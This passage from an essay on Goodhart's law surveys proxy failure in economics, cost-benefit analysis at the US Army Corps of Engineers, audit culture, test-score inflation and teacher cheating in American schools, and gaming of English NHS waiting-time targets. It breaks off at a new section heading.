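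The loss also depends on how much the tasks compete for effort. If *g* is 0, the teacher puts one unit into unmeasured work whatever the reward, and a reward of 1 raises the value to the school from 4 to 5 (again with *k* at 3). If *g* is negative, each task makes the other easier, and a reward for one increases effort on both. A teacher who helps her pupils to read well, for example, may find it easier to interest them in history. A critic of rewarding a measure therefore has to show both that it omits something important and that the measured work draws effort away from what it omits. Studies of schools and hospitals have since looked for evidence of this shift in effort.

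The worked example also leaves out cheating. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating. Such cheating would be a third activity, which raises the measure but contributes nothing to the goal.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer knows what the unmeasured work is worth and sets the reward accordingly. A donor or a government department often doesn't know *k* or *g*, and asks for a number partly because it can't judge the work. It may therefore set a strong reward where the model recommends a weak one. The institution may know that the reward is too strong but be unable to refuse the money.

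### Four versions of Goodhart's law

Economists' models of effort don't cover every way a proxy can fail. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants, which call for different remedies.

- In the regressional variant, the proxy is an imperfect guide, so choosing the highest scores also selects for luck and other irrelevant factors. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person is unlikely to be the best player. Nobody needs to react to the measure for this to happen.
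- In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds over the usual range breaks down at the extremes. Cutting an hour-long interview to 30 minutes may increase placements, but cutting it to five probably won't.
- In the causal variant, the proxy and the goal go together but the proxy doesn't cause the goal, so raising one doesn't raise the other. Manheim gives the example of a teacher who notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and then awards marks for asking questions.
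- In the adversarial variant, people with aims of their own exploit the measure, as the charity that booked 70% of its finance director's time as programme work did.

A better measure of basketball skill would help with the first problem. Keeping the measure secret would not, but it could help with the fourth, since people find it harder to exploit a rule they don't know. To prevent manipulation, Manheim also suggests using several measures, choosing among them at random, and choosing one only after the work is done. He acknowledges that secrecy makes a system seem less fair and weakens trust. Secrecy is especially awkward when an institution is accountable to outsiders, who want a measure they can check for themselves.

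### Does competition keep proxies honest?

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) tried to explain such cases from many fields with one theory, which they call proxy failure. In their terms, a regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy. Pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and can be raised in ways that don't serve the goal. Their opening example is from Hanoi in 1902, where French officials offered a bounty for dead rats, and then for rats' tails. People delivered thousands of tails, but live rats without tails appeared in the streets, and some residents bred rats for the money.

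John and colleagues argue that a proxy can fail without anyone intending it. Some marsupials give birth to more young than they have teats, and the newborns race to reach one. Speed is the mother's proxy for health, so evolution favours newborns with unusually strong forearms, even over healthier rivals that have grown more uniformly. The journal published the article in 2024 with replies from other researchers. Some disputed the comparison, and one reply denied that the marsupial race is a failure. The biological example shows that a proxy can go wrong without dishonesty, but it is limited evidence about institutions, where people can notice the problem and object.

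John and colleagues' more useful claim for understanding institutions is that competition limits proxy failure inside firms. If a firm rewards its staff for the wrong things, its profits should eventually fall, and then its managers will change the measures or it may go bankrupt. Economists have often gone further and treated the survival of a practice, such as the fixed wage, as evidence that it is the best one available. John and colleagues are more cautious, because competition may not have had time to correct a new way of manipulating a measure. They mention the American bank Wells Fargo, where, despite competition, excessive sales incentives led staff to open accounts without customers' knowledge.

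Even when competition works, it protects the firm's goal of making a profit, and a profitable firm can still pollute a river. John and colleagues expect proxies to drift further where the institution faces little pressure. In the story they use as an illustration, officials rewarded a Soviet factory for the number of nails it made, and it produced millions of flimsy ones. When officials switched to rewarding weight, the factory made a single enormous nail. John and colleagues acknowledge that the story is apocryphal, so it is not evidence that planned economies suffered more from the problem.

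The reasoning behind it is still plausible and applies to many institutions that must justify themselves to outsiders, such as charities whose donors never see the results. If donors choose charities by overhead ratio, competition for donations increases the pressure to improve that proxy.

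## The 1990s: research traces official numbers to outside distrust

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model starts with an employer deciding how strongly to reward a measure. It doesn't explain why so many public bodies began to justify themselves in numbers. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the American historian Theodore Porter argued that institutions adopted fixed rules of calculation when they faced distrust from outsiders and were too weak to insist on their own judgement.

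In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, Porter (1996) uses income tax to explain why people put up with detailed rules. If a government let citizens decide their own fair share of tax, they would dwell on their hardships and their unpaid services to society. Expert officials might judge what each person owed better than the tax code does, but their decisions would vary from place to place, and people would soon suspect them of abusing their power. So tax authorities write detailed rules, and accountants look for loopholes in them.

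A rule that anyone can check suits people who have no reason to trust one another, but it takes discretion away from experts. American accountants lost their discretion this way. In the 1920s and 1930s, some of their leaders argued that figures alone could mislead and that investors would do better to rely on a professional's interpretation, but they largely failed. The profession had to set up its own standards board to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, from dictating all its standards.

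### The Army engineers

Porter's longest case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds waterways and flood defences. According to Nguyen's summary of the history, the Corps chose projects for over a century by weighing many kinds of value in words. It did not use cost-benefit analysis, which compares a project's expected benefits, in money, with its costs. The engineers had definite ideas about which rivers suited a canal or dam and where farms and factories would welcome one, and they negotiated with politicians throughout.

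The Corps did produce some figures. According to a summary of Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, people in the early twentieth century usually accepted them on the Corps's authority, so there was little need for a standard method. In 1927 Congress told the Corps to study every major US river basin. The National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) describes how the Corps used rough estimates of benefits and costs in the resulting reports to discipline its growing programme.

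Water projects were also political favours. The members of Congress who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their districts, and critics accused the Corps of pork-barrelling, or spending public money to please particular politicians and their voters. The Corps couldn't refute the charge with a written account of a river's needs, because engineers who had picked the site as a favour could have written the same account.

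Federal flood control grew piecemeal before the Flood Control Act of 1936. *The Origins and Development of Federal Flood Control Policy* (Jenkins and Gray, 2025) traces how that Act and two earlier laws, the first in 1917, made flood control a clear federal responsibility. The 1936 Act allowed federal projects if the benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceeded the estimated costs. From then on, the Corps had to find a benefit-cost ratio above one before Congress could authorise a project. Porter described the Act as a heroic attempt by Congress to "control its own bad habits".

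The Act caused no abrupt change. But spending on water projects grew enormously during the Depression, and the larger sums attracted stronger opponents. Electricity companies objected to competition from public dams, and railways to competition from public canals. Both sent representatives to congressional hearings, which had previously been friendly, and made the Corps explain how it forecast freight and chose interest rates. The electricity companies complained, for example, that the Corps exaggerated the benefits of its dams by ignoring how demand for power varies over a day. The companies won few of these disputes, but they made it much harder for the Corps to defend a figure by appealing to its engineers' judgement.

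Other government agencies caused the Corps more serious trouble. The Bureau of Reclamation built irrigation dams in the dry West, often on rivers where the Corps wanted to control floods. Both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive made the choice between them depend on whether irrigation or flood control would bring greater benefits. Each agency measured benefits in its own way, and their results contradicted each other. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight went on for more than a decade.

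To avoid more such fights, the agencies tried to agree on one method. A speaker in a U.S. Army Corps of Engineers oral history recalled that "everybody was doing it different". When negotiation failed, the agencies brought in academic economists to give their makeshift techniques a basis in theory. The Bureau of the Budget, and later the courts, supervised the work. By about 1960, cost-benefit analysis had developed from local office practices into a body of economic principles.

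Nguyen attributes the change mainly to Congress, whose members lacked the expertise to assess the Corps's qualitative reasoning. Porter puts more weight on companies and rival agencies, and says congressional committees seldom looked hard at the Corps's sums because their members wanted the projects. The electricity companies don't fit the second step of the chain described earlier, in which the overseer lacks expertise or time, because they knew more about electricity than the Corps did. They asked for calculations because they distrusted the Corps and wanted to beat it. So an institution may have to adopt a fixed measure even when its critics understand the work, if neither side will accept the other's judgement.

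### What the ratio left out

A benefit enters the benefit-cost ratio only if someone puts a price on it. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *John W. Morris*, General Morris of the Corps called the ratio "an over-used and misused tool" and said it had come to symbolise indifference to environmental and other effects that nobody could compute. Morris, who built such projects, also thought the calculations consistently understated their benefits.

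The ratio also ignores who benefits. A levee that saves one landowner $2 million counts as much as one that saves 1,000 families $2,000 each. The 1936 Act had a second condition, concerning people's lives and "social security", meaning the security of their livelihoods. But supporters and opponents could argue indefinitely about whether a project met that condition, whereas they could check whether its ratio was above one.

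Officials have since tried to bring some of these values back. In 1983, federal water agencies adopted rules that focused on national economic development. According to a National Academies presentation on the rules' history, Congress asked for a broader approach in 2007 and had to ask again in 2020.

### Why British actuaries could refuse

Porter contrasts the Corps with Victorian Britain's actuaries, who worked out what life insurers should charge and how much they should hold in reserve. In 1853 a House of Commons committee investigated life insurance. Many new companies had appeared, some of them dishonest, and a family could pay premiums for decades before discovering that its insurer had no money. One possible remedy was to make every company publish accounts in the same form so the public could compare them.

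The actuaries told the committee that no formula could establish whether a company was sound, because that depended on the health of its customers, the return on its investments and the age of its policies. A reserve that was ample for one company might ruin another. They asked Parliament to trust the judgement of skilled and honourable men. The actuaries held off fixed rules, but the American accountants made a similar argument 70 years later and lost.

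Porter's explanation is mostly about social standing. The actuaries were a small profession whose leaders knew one another. They dealt with members of Parliament as fellow gentlemen, and Parliament disliked interfering in private business. They also had no rival like the Bureau of Reclamation, with its own experts and calculations, to contradict them in public.

Their resistance was only partly successful. The Albert, a large life insurer, collapsed in 1869, and the next year Parliament passed a law requiring insurers to have an actuary investigate their finances at set intervals and to send the government a summary in a prescribed form. In 1874 The Spectator welcomed an official report based on these returns because, for the first time, an ordinary man could choose an insurer with some intelligence. The law let outsiders see the actuary's conclusions but left the method of valuation to him.

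Trusting experts to work in private can also fail. The actuaries' standing let them keep their discretion, whether or not they all deserved it. In *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book for Issues in Science and Technology, Jerome Ravetz describes British regulation as closed, informal and paternalistic. He attributes much of the "mad cow" epidemic, an outbreak of fatal brain disease in cattle, to government complacency, including the failure to create a database of affected animals.

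### Box-office returns

The National Endowment for the Arts, the federal agency that funds the arts in the United States, had much less standing. In its early years, critics accused it of corruption, nepotism and pork-barrelling. The sociologist Jennifer Lena told the story in a 2019 history of American art, and in Nguyen's retelling, congressional overseers charged the endowment with mishandling its funds because the plays it supported had done poorly at the box office.

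The endowment could have replied that a play was daring or groundbreaking, but its overseers would still have suspected it of favouritism. Ticket sales were on the public record, and anyone could understand them.

Ticket sales were an especially poor proxy for the endowment's success. A play that is sure to make a profit can usually find private backers, so an agency that funded only such plays would be paying for work that would have gone ahead anyway. An agency that wants the public to see more theatre should worry about empty seats, but the overseers treated low takings as evidence of misconduct, even though a grant-maker supporting experimental work should expect them often. The story is evidence of the pressure on the endowment, but it doesn't establish that the endowment then chose more commercial plays.

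### Did the numbers restrain favouritism?

Defenders of the cost-benefit test can answer that the Corps's old method was not a model of expert judgement either. Porter himself calls it a patronage system. In *The Greatest Number*, a Triple Canopy interview, he also accepts that people with discretion may respond to the suffering of those close to them when they should be distributing resources rationally. He says this can happen without ill will and is especially bad for anyone whom others see as different. He would keep rules but temper them with professional discretion.

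Some evidence suggests that the Corps's procedures restrained it. According to the National Academies, its review board acted on 339 project reports from 1966 to 1970. The board rejected 141, sent 29 back for more study and approved 169, 35 of them with significant changes. Only 134, or about 40%, were approved without significant changes. But the figures don't show how many of the rejected projects failed on the ratio, or how many the board would have rejected without one. The board's superiors could also overrule it.

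Congress could change how the Corps calculated the benefit-cost ratio. Suppose a railway charges $10 a ton and barges on a new canal would charge $7. At current prices, the canal saves shippers $3 a ton. But the railway might respond by cutting its price to $8, its actual cost of carrying the goods. The canal then saves $1 a ton in real costs, and the other $2 merely moves from the railway to its customers. If the canal would carry a million tons and cost $2 million a year, its ratio is 1.5 using current prices and 0.5 using real costs.

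In the 1960s the Corps decided to account for competition in this way. Resources' *Waterway Criteria* praises the decision as rational and even courageous, given that the Corps built what Congress ordered. Congress promptly blocked it with an amendment to the law that created the Department of Transportation. The amendment required the Corps to use current freight rates, so the rule was still entirely mechanical but now favoured canals.

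The Corps could also distort the figures itself. When a team under the economist Donald Sweeney failed to justify larger locks on the upper Mississippi, generals disbanded it and told a new team to find a "reasonably plausible" rationale. According to Grist, the new team inflated benefits and ignored costs until the ratio was favourable, but it kept copying Sweeney into its emails, and he made the affair public. A ratio can't stop an agency that has already decided what to build, but it let Sweeney point to particular numbers that the team had distorted. He would have had much less to expose if the generals had only needed to declare that the locks were necessary.

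Politicians can still do favours when benefit-cost ratios are calculated honestly. Suppose Congress can afford two of five equally expensive projects, with ratios of 3.0, 2.0, 1.4, 1.1 and 0.7. The test excludes only the last, so a committee can pass over the best two and build the projects at 1.4 and 1.1 because they are in its members' districts. The test probably stopped some bad projects and made dishonesty easier to detect, but the remaining choices were still political and the arguments continued. A Cato Institute article on flood control in Washington State's Chehalis Basin argues that cost-benefit analysis contributed to the deadlock there.

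### Power and the audit explosion

In Porter's cases, outsiders mostly examined an institution's figures. Michael Power, an accounting lecturer at the London School of Economics, studied what happens when outsiders ask for assurance that the institution checks itself. He described the trend in a 1994 pamphlet, *The Audit Explosion*, and at length in a 1997 book, *The Audit Society*. In the book, he observes that since the early 1980s Britain and North America had added medical, environmental, teaching and many other audits to financial ones, and he traces this growth to political demands for accountability.

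An auditor of a university can't attend every lecture, and often couldn't judge the ones she did attend. But she can check whether the university has a system for controlling their quality, such as written aims for each course and feedback forms that students fill in and a committee reads. Power calls this "the control of control". A department with bad lectures could pass such an audit if its committee had recorded the complaints and agreed on an action plan.

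The department needs the right records to pass, so it has to organise its work to produce them. Power calls this making the work auditable. He describes two extreme outcomes.

Decoupling means that the organisation keeps its paperwork separate from its practice. The university hires a quality officer to write the aims and file the forms, while the lecturers teach as before. The audit costs money and falsely reassures outsiders, but it does little harm to teaching. The second Mississippi team's calculation was similarly decoupled, because the generals wanted the locks whatever the ratio was.

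In colonisation, the audit's values become part of the work. A lecturer might drop a seminar that follows the students' questions, because she can't state its outcomes in advance, and instead teach a course with a tidy list of aims. Changing her conduct to suit the measure is the sixth step of the chain. If she comes to believe that good teaching consists of a tidy list of aims, she has reached the seventh.

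Both outcomes can occur in the same university. Its professors may have enough standing to ignore the quality officer, while its junior lecturers rewrite their courses. Similarly, the actuaries kept the freedom to use their own judgment, which the Corps lost.

In an article for The Independent when the pamphlet came out, Power accepted that both government and business tend towards fraud and waste without strict outside oversight. He did not want to abolish audits, but he complained that Britain had taken a narrow idea of audit too far and let it displace other kinds of accountability, such as local and face-to-face ones.

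### How good is Power's evidence?

Power (2000), in *The audit society - second thoughts*, concedes that many of his book's claims need more empirical support, especially the claim that the explosion happened outside Britain. He also suggests that his arguments apply to other kinds of monitoring, even if the word "audit" has become less important. That makes the theory broader but harder to refute, because a fall in the number of audits would no longer count against it. A rise might not support it either, if managers had renamed their old inspections as audits.

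Other scholars nonetheless took up the idea enthusiastically. Maltby (2007), in *There is no such thing as an audit society*, begins her critique by noting how widely Power's terms had spread through the social sciences and into journalism. Power's own prolific writing accounted for some of this spread, and admirers accounted for much of it. Repetition can make a thesis look better supported than it is, since 50 articles that cite the audit explosion may add no new evidence that it happened.

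Decoupling and colonisation are also both ways for an audit to go wrong, so they leave out the possibility that it works. Power can call it decoupling if a hospital carries on as before and colonisation if it changes, but the change may be an improvement, for example if the audit made surgeons notice an avoidable infection. A researcher would have to examine the patients to find out, because a hospital that had cut its infections could give the auditor the same paperwork as one that had only improved its filing.

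## 1990 to today: evidence from school tests and hospital targets

A parent can't tell from a school's rising test scores whether its pupils have learned more. In the 1980s, many American states and school districts began using tests to hold teachers and schools accountable, not only to follow pupils' progress. Scores rose, but in 1988 J. J. Cannell reported that almost every state claimed to be above the national average. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average.

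Researchers can check such gains with an audit measure, here a second test with no reward attached. Pupils who have improved at mathematics should score higher on any sensible mathematics test. If their scores rise only on the test that decides their school's reputation, they have probably learned how to do well on that test rather than more mathematics.

### A test the schools had stopped preparing for

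In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied a large, poor urban district that they agreed not to name. Until 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test, called Test C in the paper. It then switched to a similar one, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again to 840 third-graders in 36 of the district's schools.

The scores are grade equivalents, in which each 0.1 is a month of schooling. An average American third-grader scores 3.7 in the spring, when the district held its tests.

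| Year | Test | Were schools preparing pupils for it? | Median school's mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | C | Yes | 4.25 |
| 1987 | B | No, it was new | 3.7 |
| 1990 | B | Yes | 4.3 |
| 1990 | C | No, not for four years | 3.8, or 3.7 against newer national norms |

The district's own scores rose by six months between 1987 and 1990. But on a test the schools weren't preparing for, the median school scored about 3.7 in both years, so pupils may have made little or no real progress in mathematics. Scores on Test C had fallen by four months since 1986, but pupils hadn't necessarily got worse. Teachers in 1986 were probably preparing pupils for Test C, which would have inflated the earlier score too.

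Low motivation on a test that doesn't count probably doesn't explain the gap. A few weeks after the official Test B, Koretz and colleagues gave about 135 pupils a parallel form with different questions of the same kind. Nothing depended on it, yet the results differed from the official scores by no more than a month of schooling, although the extra practice may have hidden some loss of effort. The result also suggests that teachers weren't drilling pupils in the exact questions, since pupils did about as well on new questions in the same style.

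About 750 pupils took both tests in 1990, so the comparison is between the same children. In mathematics, the median pupil was at the 67th percentile nationally on Test B and 16 points lower on Test C. Other pupils took a test with the same content as Test B but different kinds of question, some of them open-ended. They did 15 points worse on it in mathematics, even after the researchers adjusted for its greater difficulty using results from two other districts.

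The gap varied widely between schools. Five of the 36 scored at least a year lower in mathematics on Test C than on Test B, and one scored more than three years lower. In reading, the two tests agreed fairly closely in 1990, but the median school's score on Test B had risen by only a month since 1987, so there was little gain that could have been inflated.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this line of research, objects that the study does not identify the district or the tests it used. This is a weakness, because nobody else can check the result. But Koretz and colleagues had little choice. Many districts refused to take part, and one withdrew weeks before the testing because it feared the political consequences of being identified. An institution that answers to the public for its scores has good reason to avoid a second test that might discredit them.

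### How scores can rise without more learning

A test covers only a sample of what pupils should know. Suppose a mathematics course has 100 topics and the test always covers the same 25. At first, pupils know 60 of the 100, including 15 of the 25 on the test, so they score 60%. Their teacher then spends more time on the tested topics and less on the others, until the pupils know 22 of the tested topics and 38 of the other 75. They still know 60 topics, but their score has risen to 88%. They would score about 60% on a new test of 25 topics drawn at random from all 100.

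This is the shift of effort that Holmstrom and Milgrom modelled, and it can occur even if the test is good and all 25 topics are worth knowing. Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, argues that matching a test to the curriculum is not enough to prevent inflation. A commentary in Education Week (2008) adds that teachers can prepare pupils narrowly for a test only if they can predict its content, format or scoring.

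In the 1990s, Kentucky tried to build a better test, tied to the state's standards for what pupils should learn. Fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose sharply from 1992 to 1994, while Kentucky's scores on a national test with no stakes fell slightly. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), teachers attributed the early gains far more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills. However, Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reported that Kentucky's reading scores on the national test rose between 1994 and 1998, and that the gain remained after a researcher accounted for pupils with disabilities whom schools had left out.

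### State tests and the national test

The national test is the National Assessment of Educational Progress, or NAEP. No scores are published for individual pupils or schools, so teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for it. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the test can cover more of the subject.

In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared Texan pupils' results on NAEP and the state test. Pupils had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and the results affected teachers' appraisals and sometimes their pay. Scores on the state test rose so much that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), depending on ethnic group. For comparison, Tennessee pupils in small classes scored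 about 0.25 standard deviations higher in reading than those in large ones.

On NAEP, the gain was only 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. On the state test, Black and Hispanic pupils also appeared to be catching up with white pupils, but on NAEP the gains were nearly equal. The state test therefore exaggerated overall progress and probably misled Texans about inequality.

Texas's NAEP scores in fourth-grade mathematics rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, well above the national gain, though gains on the state test were even larger. Accountability may have helped, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of everything else that changed in Texas schools. In fourth-grade reading and eighth-grade mathematics, the state's NAEP gains were close to the nation's.

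A broader comparison suggests that Texas was an extreme case. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared state test and NAEP results for all the states whose tests stayed comparable from one NAEP year to the next between 2009 and 2024, excluding the pandemic. On average, state scores rose about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years. Two earlier estimates, from 26 states in 2003 to 2005 and from four states in the 1990s, were about 0.08. In Texas, the difference in reading gains over four years was at least 0.18 for every group, compared with about 0.10 at the later national average rate.

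This gap may overstate inflation, because states may teach and test things that NAEP doesn't cover, and pupils may really improve at those. NAEP is also an imprecise audit measure. It tests only about 1,750 pupils per state in each subject and grade, and Reardon and colleagues estimate that about half of the variation between states in two-year NAEP trends is noise. If a state's own scores rise while its NAEP scores stay flat over a single pair of years, that is weak evidence of inflation. But noise largely cancels out over hundreds of comparisons, so a gap that persists across them is hard to attribute to noise.

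### Catching teachers who cheat

Some teachers raise test scores by cheating. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) looked for teachers and administrators who had changed pupils' answer sheets, given out answers or taught from a stolen copy of the test. It used the answers that every Chicago pupil in grades 3 to 8 gave on a standardized test between 1993 and 2000.

They began with unusual swings in scores. If a teacher fakes a gain, it should vanish the next year, when the same pupils have a different teacher. Jacob and Levitt ranked every class by how much its pupils' scores rose, with 0 for the smallest gain and 1 for the largest. They then calculated

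(rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)².

A class that ranks 0.95 this year and whose pupils rank 0.10 the next gets 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. A class with an excellent teacher might rank 0.95 and then 0.60, which gives 0.90 + 0.16 = 1.06. An ordinary class that ranks 0.50 in both years gets 0.50.

They also looked for suspicious answers. The easiest way to cheat is to fill in the same run of questions on many sheets, so they searched each class for the block of identical answers least likely to occur by chance. They checked whether pupils gave unexpectedly similar answers across the whole test, and whether the similarity was concentrated in a few questions. Finally, they looked for classes that got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

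Either sign alone can appear without cheating. For example, pupils may give similar answers because their teacher emphasised certain topics. Jacob and Levitt's main insight was that the two signs are nearly unrelated in honest classes. Suppose 10% of classes have suspicious swings and 10% have suspicious answers. If the two were unrelated, only about 1% of classes would have both. If 5% have both, cheating is the most likely explanation for most of them.

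Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated in 2003 that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5% of Chicago's elementary classes each year. The true figure is probably higher, because their method can't detect a teacher who gives pupils extra time. It also missed many moderate cases when they tested it on answer sheets they had altered themselves.

The best evidence that the researchers had found cheating came from a retest. With the school district's help, they retested some of the classes under conditions that prevented teachers from interfering. Scores fell sharply in the suspected classes, while the other classes kept their gains. This kind of audit measure checks whether pupils earned their scores, but not whether the test covers what they should know.

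Teachers cheated more when the stakes were higher. In 1996 new leaders at the Chicago schools made the test much more important, especially for low-achieving pupils. Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago* describes how the district began by ending "social promotion", which meant moving pupils up a grade with their classmates even when they were behind. Cheating then rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in others. It was less common in classes with many pupils whose scores didn't count. The problem predated these changes, however. When researchers retested 40 Chicago schools in the mid-1980s, the 23 that had aroused suspicion did much worse than the rest.

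Ending social promotion can also raise scores in a misleading way, even when no one cheats. Klein and colleagues note that when schools hold back weak pupils, average scores tend to rise in each grade but fall at each age. A parent who compares this year's fifth grade with last year's may be comparing older children with younger ones.

Cheating probably explains only a small part of score inflation. In one class that Jacob and Levitt suspected, pupils gained 1.7 grade equivalents in a year instead of the usual 1. If 5% of classes gained an extra 0.7 this way, the district's average would rise by 0.035, or about a third of a month. The gap that Koretz and colleagues found was about six months. They studied a different district, and the true rate of cheating may be well above 5%, but the difference is so large that ordinary test preparation probably matters more than cheating. If so, punishing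 cheats would leave most of the problem in place, because most of the teachers responsible have broken no rule.

### Stars for hospitals

England began a similar experiment with hospitals in 2001. The Department of Health gave each organisation in the National Health Service (NHS) a yearly rating of up to three stars, based on about 50 kinds of target, of which a few "key targets", mostly for waiting times, mattered most. Managers of badly rated organisations risked public shaming and dismissal, while well-rated organisations faced less inspection. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this system "targets and terror".

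Bevan and Hood divide what the government wants from a hospital into three parts. The first has good measures, which they compare to dials because an overseer can read the result directly. Waiting time seems to be one. The second has only imperfect measures, which they compare to tin openers. A high death rate, for example, is a reason to investigate a hospital, but the hospital may just treat sicker patients. The third, which includes much of the quality of care, has no usable measure. Hospitals also do work that the government has given lower priority and left out of the targets.

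When governments manage by targets, they judge an institution's whole performance by the part they measure. That is safe only if neglecting the rest does little harm, or if managers don't neglect it. When a hospital meets its targets, the government can't tell whether all is well, whether the hospital has neglected unmeasured work, whether it has met the letter of the target without serving its purpose, or whether someone has altered the figures.

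In the 1990s, for example, far too many children died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. Staff didn't hide the deaths, but Bevan and Hood point out that such a failure wouldn't have lowered a hospital's star rating. They also cite a study that found no relationship between hospitals' star ratings and the quality of their adult intensive care.

### Ratchets, thresholds and distorted output

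Bevan and Hood take three kinds of gaming from studies of the Soviet economy.

A ratchet effect occurs when overseers base next year's target on this year's result. Suppose a hospital could cut its costs by 6% but has been asked for 2%. If it cuts 6% now, the government will expect further cuts from that lower figure, which the managers will struggle to make. A manager who expects to stay therefore cuts a little more than 2% and keeps the rest for later. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found clear ratchet effects in health service cost targets in the 1990s.

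A threshold effect occurs when everyone has to reach the same standard. Units below it have a reason to improve, but units above it can let their performance slip. Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of urgent patients, who wait two months, and routine patients, who wait 14. The government sets a maximum wait of 12 months. The hospital makes the urgent patients wait six months and sees the routine patients after ten. The average wait is still eight months and the hospital meets its target, but the urgent patients are worse off.

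Schools face a similar temptation when officials count how many pupils pass. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and three pupils score 35, 57 and 85. A few hours of extra tuition would raise the weakest by ten marks, the middle one by four and the strongest by two. Tuition would change the pass rate only if it went to the middle pupil, so the school has a reason to tutor him even though the weakest would learn more. Klein and colleagues avoided pass rates in their Texas study partly because such rates don't reflect improvement among pupils far above or below the mark. Reardon and colleagues list schools' concentration on particular groups of pupils as one possible reason why state scores outpace NAEP scores.

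Overseers can't easily keep good hospitals from slipping without giving them a reason to hold back. If the government bases each hospital's target on its own past performance, good hospitals can't relax, but they have more reason to hold back because doing better now raises their later targets. Setting one standard for all hospitals removes that reason, but then good hospitals can slip and still meet the standard.

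Output distortion means reaching a target by neglecting important work that nobody measures. In the worst example in Bevan and Hood's study, the eye department of a major hospital had a target that covered only new patients' first appointments, and the hospital met it by cancelling and delaying follow-ups. According to a parliamentary committee, 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and this is probably an underestimate. New patients and patients with worsening glaucoma use the same kind of appointment, so effort moved almost directly from the glaucoma patients to the new ones.

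### Did patients really wait less?

According to official figures, the share of patients who spent more than four hours in hospital emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004, even though more people were using the departments. The longest permitted wait for a planned admission fell to 12 months by March 2003 and nine months by March 2004.

Ambulances are the most revealing case because their target predated the star ratings. From 1996, ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some reached only 40%. The target then became a key part of their star ratings, and by the end of 2002–03 the worst service was reaching nearly 70%. A published target had evidently not been enough for these services, which improved after the government attached consequences to it.

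Like England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had a tax-funded health service and increased spending substantially, but they didn't name and shame hospitals or punish managers for missing targets. In March 2003, virtually no patient in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned admission, according to official figures. The proportion was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Extra money alone is therefore unlikely to explain England's improvement.

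Governments define waiting times differently, so trends within each country are more reliable than these levels. The trends also support the use of targets. According to LSE's *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services*, the other three governments had decided to adopt similar targets by 2005, and waiting times then fell in each. LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure* adds that Scotland eventually matched England. The university wrote both accounts to publicise Bevan's research, and Bevan had helped to develop the star ratings while working for the health regulator. But he also published the evidence of gaming. The LSE accounts also quote Nicholas Timmins, writing for the King's Fund, a health think tank, who had "no doubt" that the approach had reduced waiting times in England.

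All of these official figures came from the hospitals themselves. The closest thing to an audit is a survey of patients. In 2002/03 most hospitals reported seeing 90% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients said the same. In 2004/05 the official figure was 96% and the patients' figure was 77%. Hospitals, patients or both were getting the times wrong. Patients had no targets to meet, yet the share who reported a wait of under four hours rose by eight points, so some of the improvement was probably real. Still, the official figures made waits of more than four hours look much rarer than patients remembered.

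Investigators also found gaming in many places. The health regulator concluded that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. In accurate records, the number of responses should fall fairly smoothly as times get longer, but some services had a spike at eight minutes and very few responses just after it. The share of emergency calls classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% at some services to more than half at others. Some services allegedly moved their depots from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more patients in time.

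Emergency departments brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring their performance. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within the four-hour target, which left fewer ambulances free for other emergencies. Another target required hospitals to move patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours, and some put the trolleys in a hallway and called them beds.

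The star ratings therefore seem to have both improved some things and encouraged manipulation. Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was genuine, or how much harm hospitals had done elsewhere. The patient survey and the comparison with the rest of the UK make it unlikely that the gains were mostly fictitious. It is much less clear whether patients as a whole were better off, because nobody measured the losses to patients such as those of the eye department.

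### Mid Staffordshire and the limits of good measures

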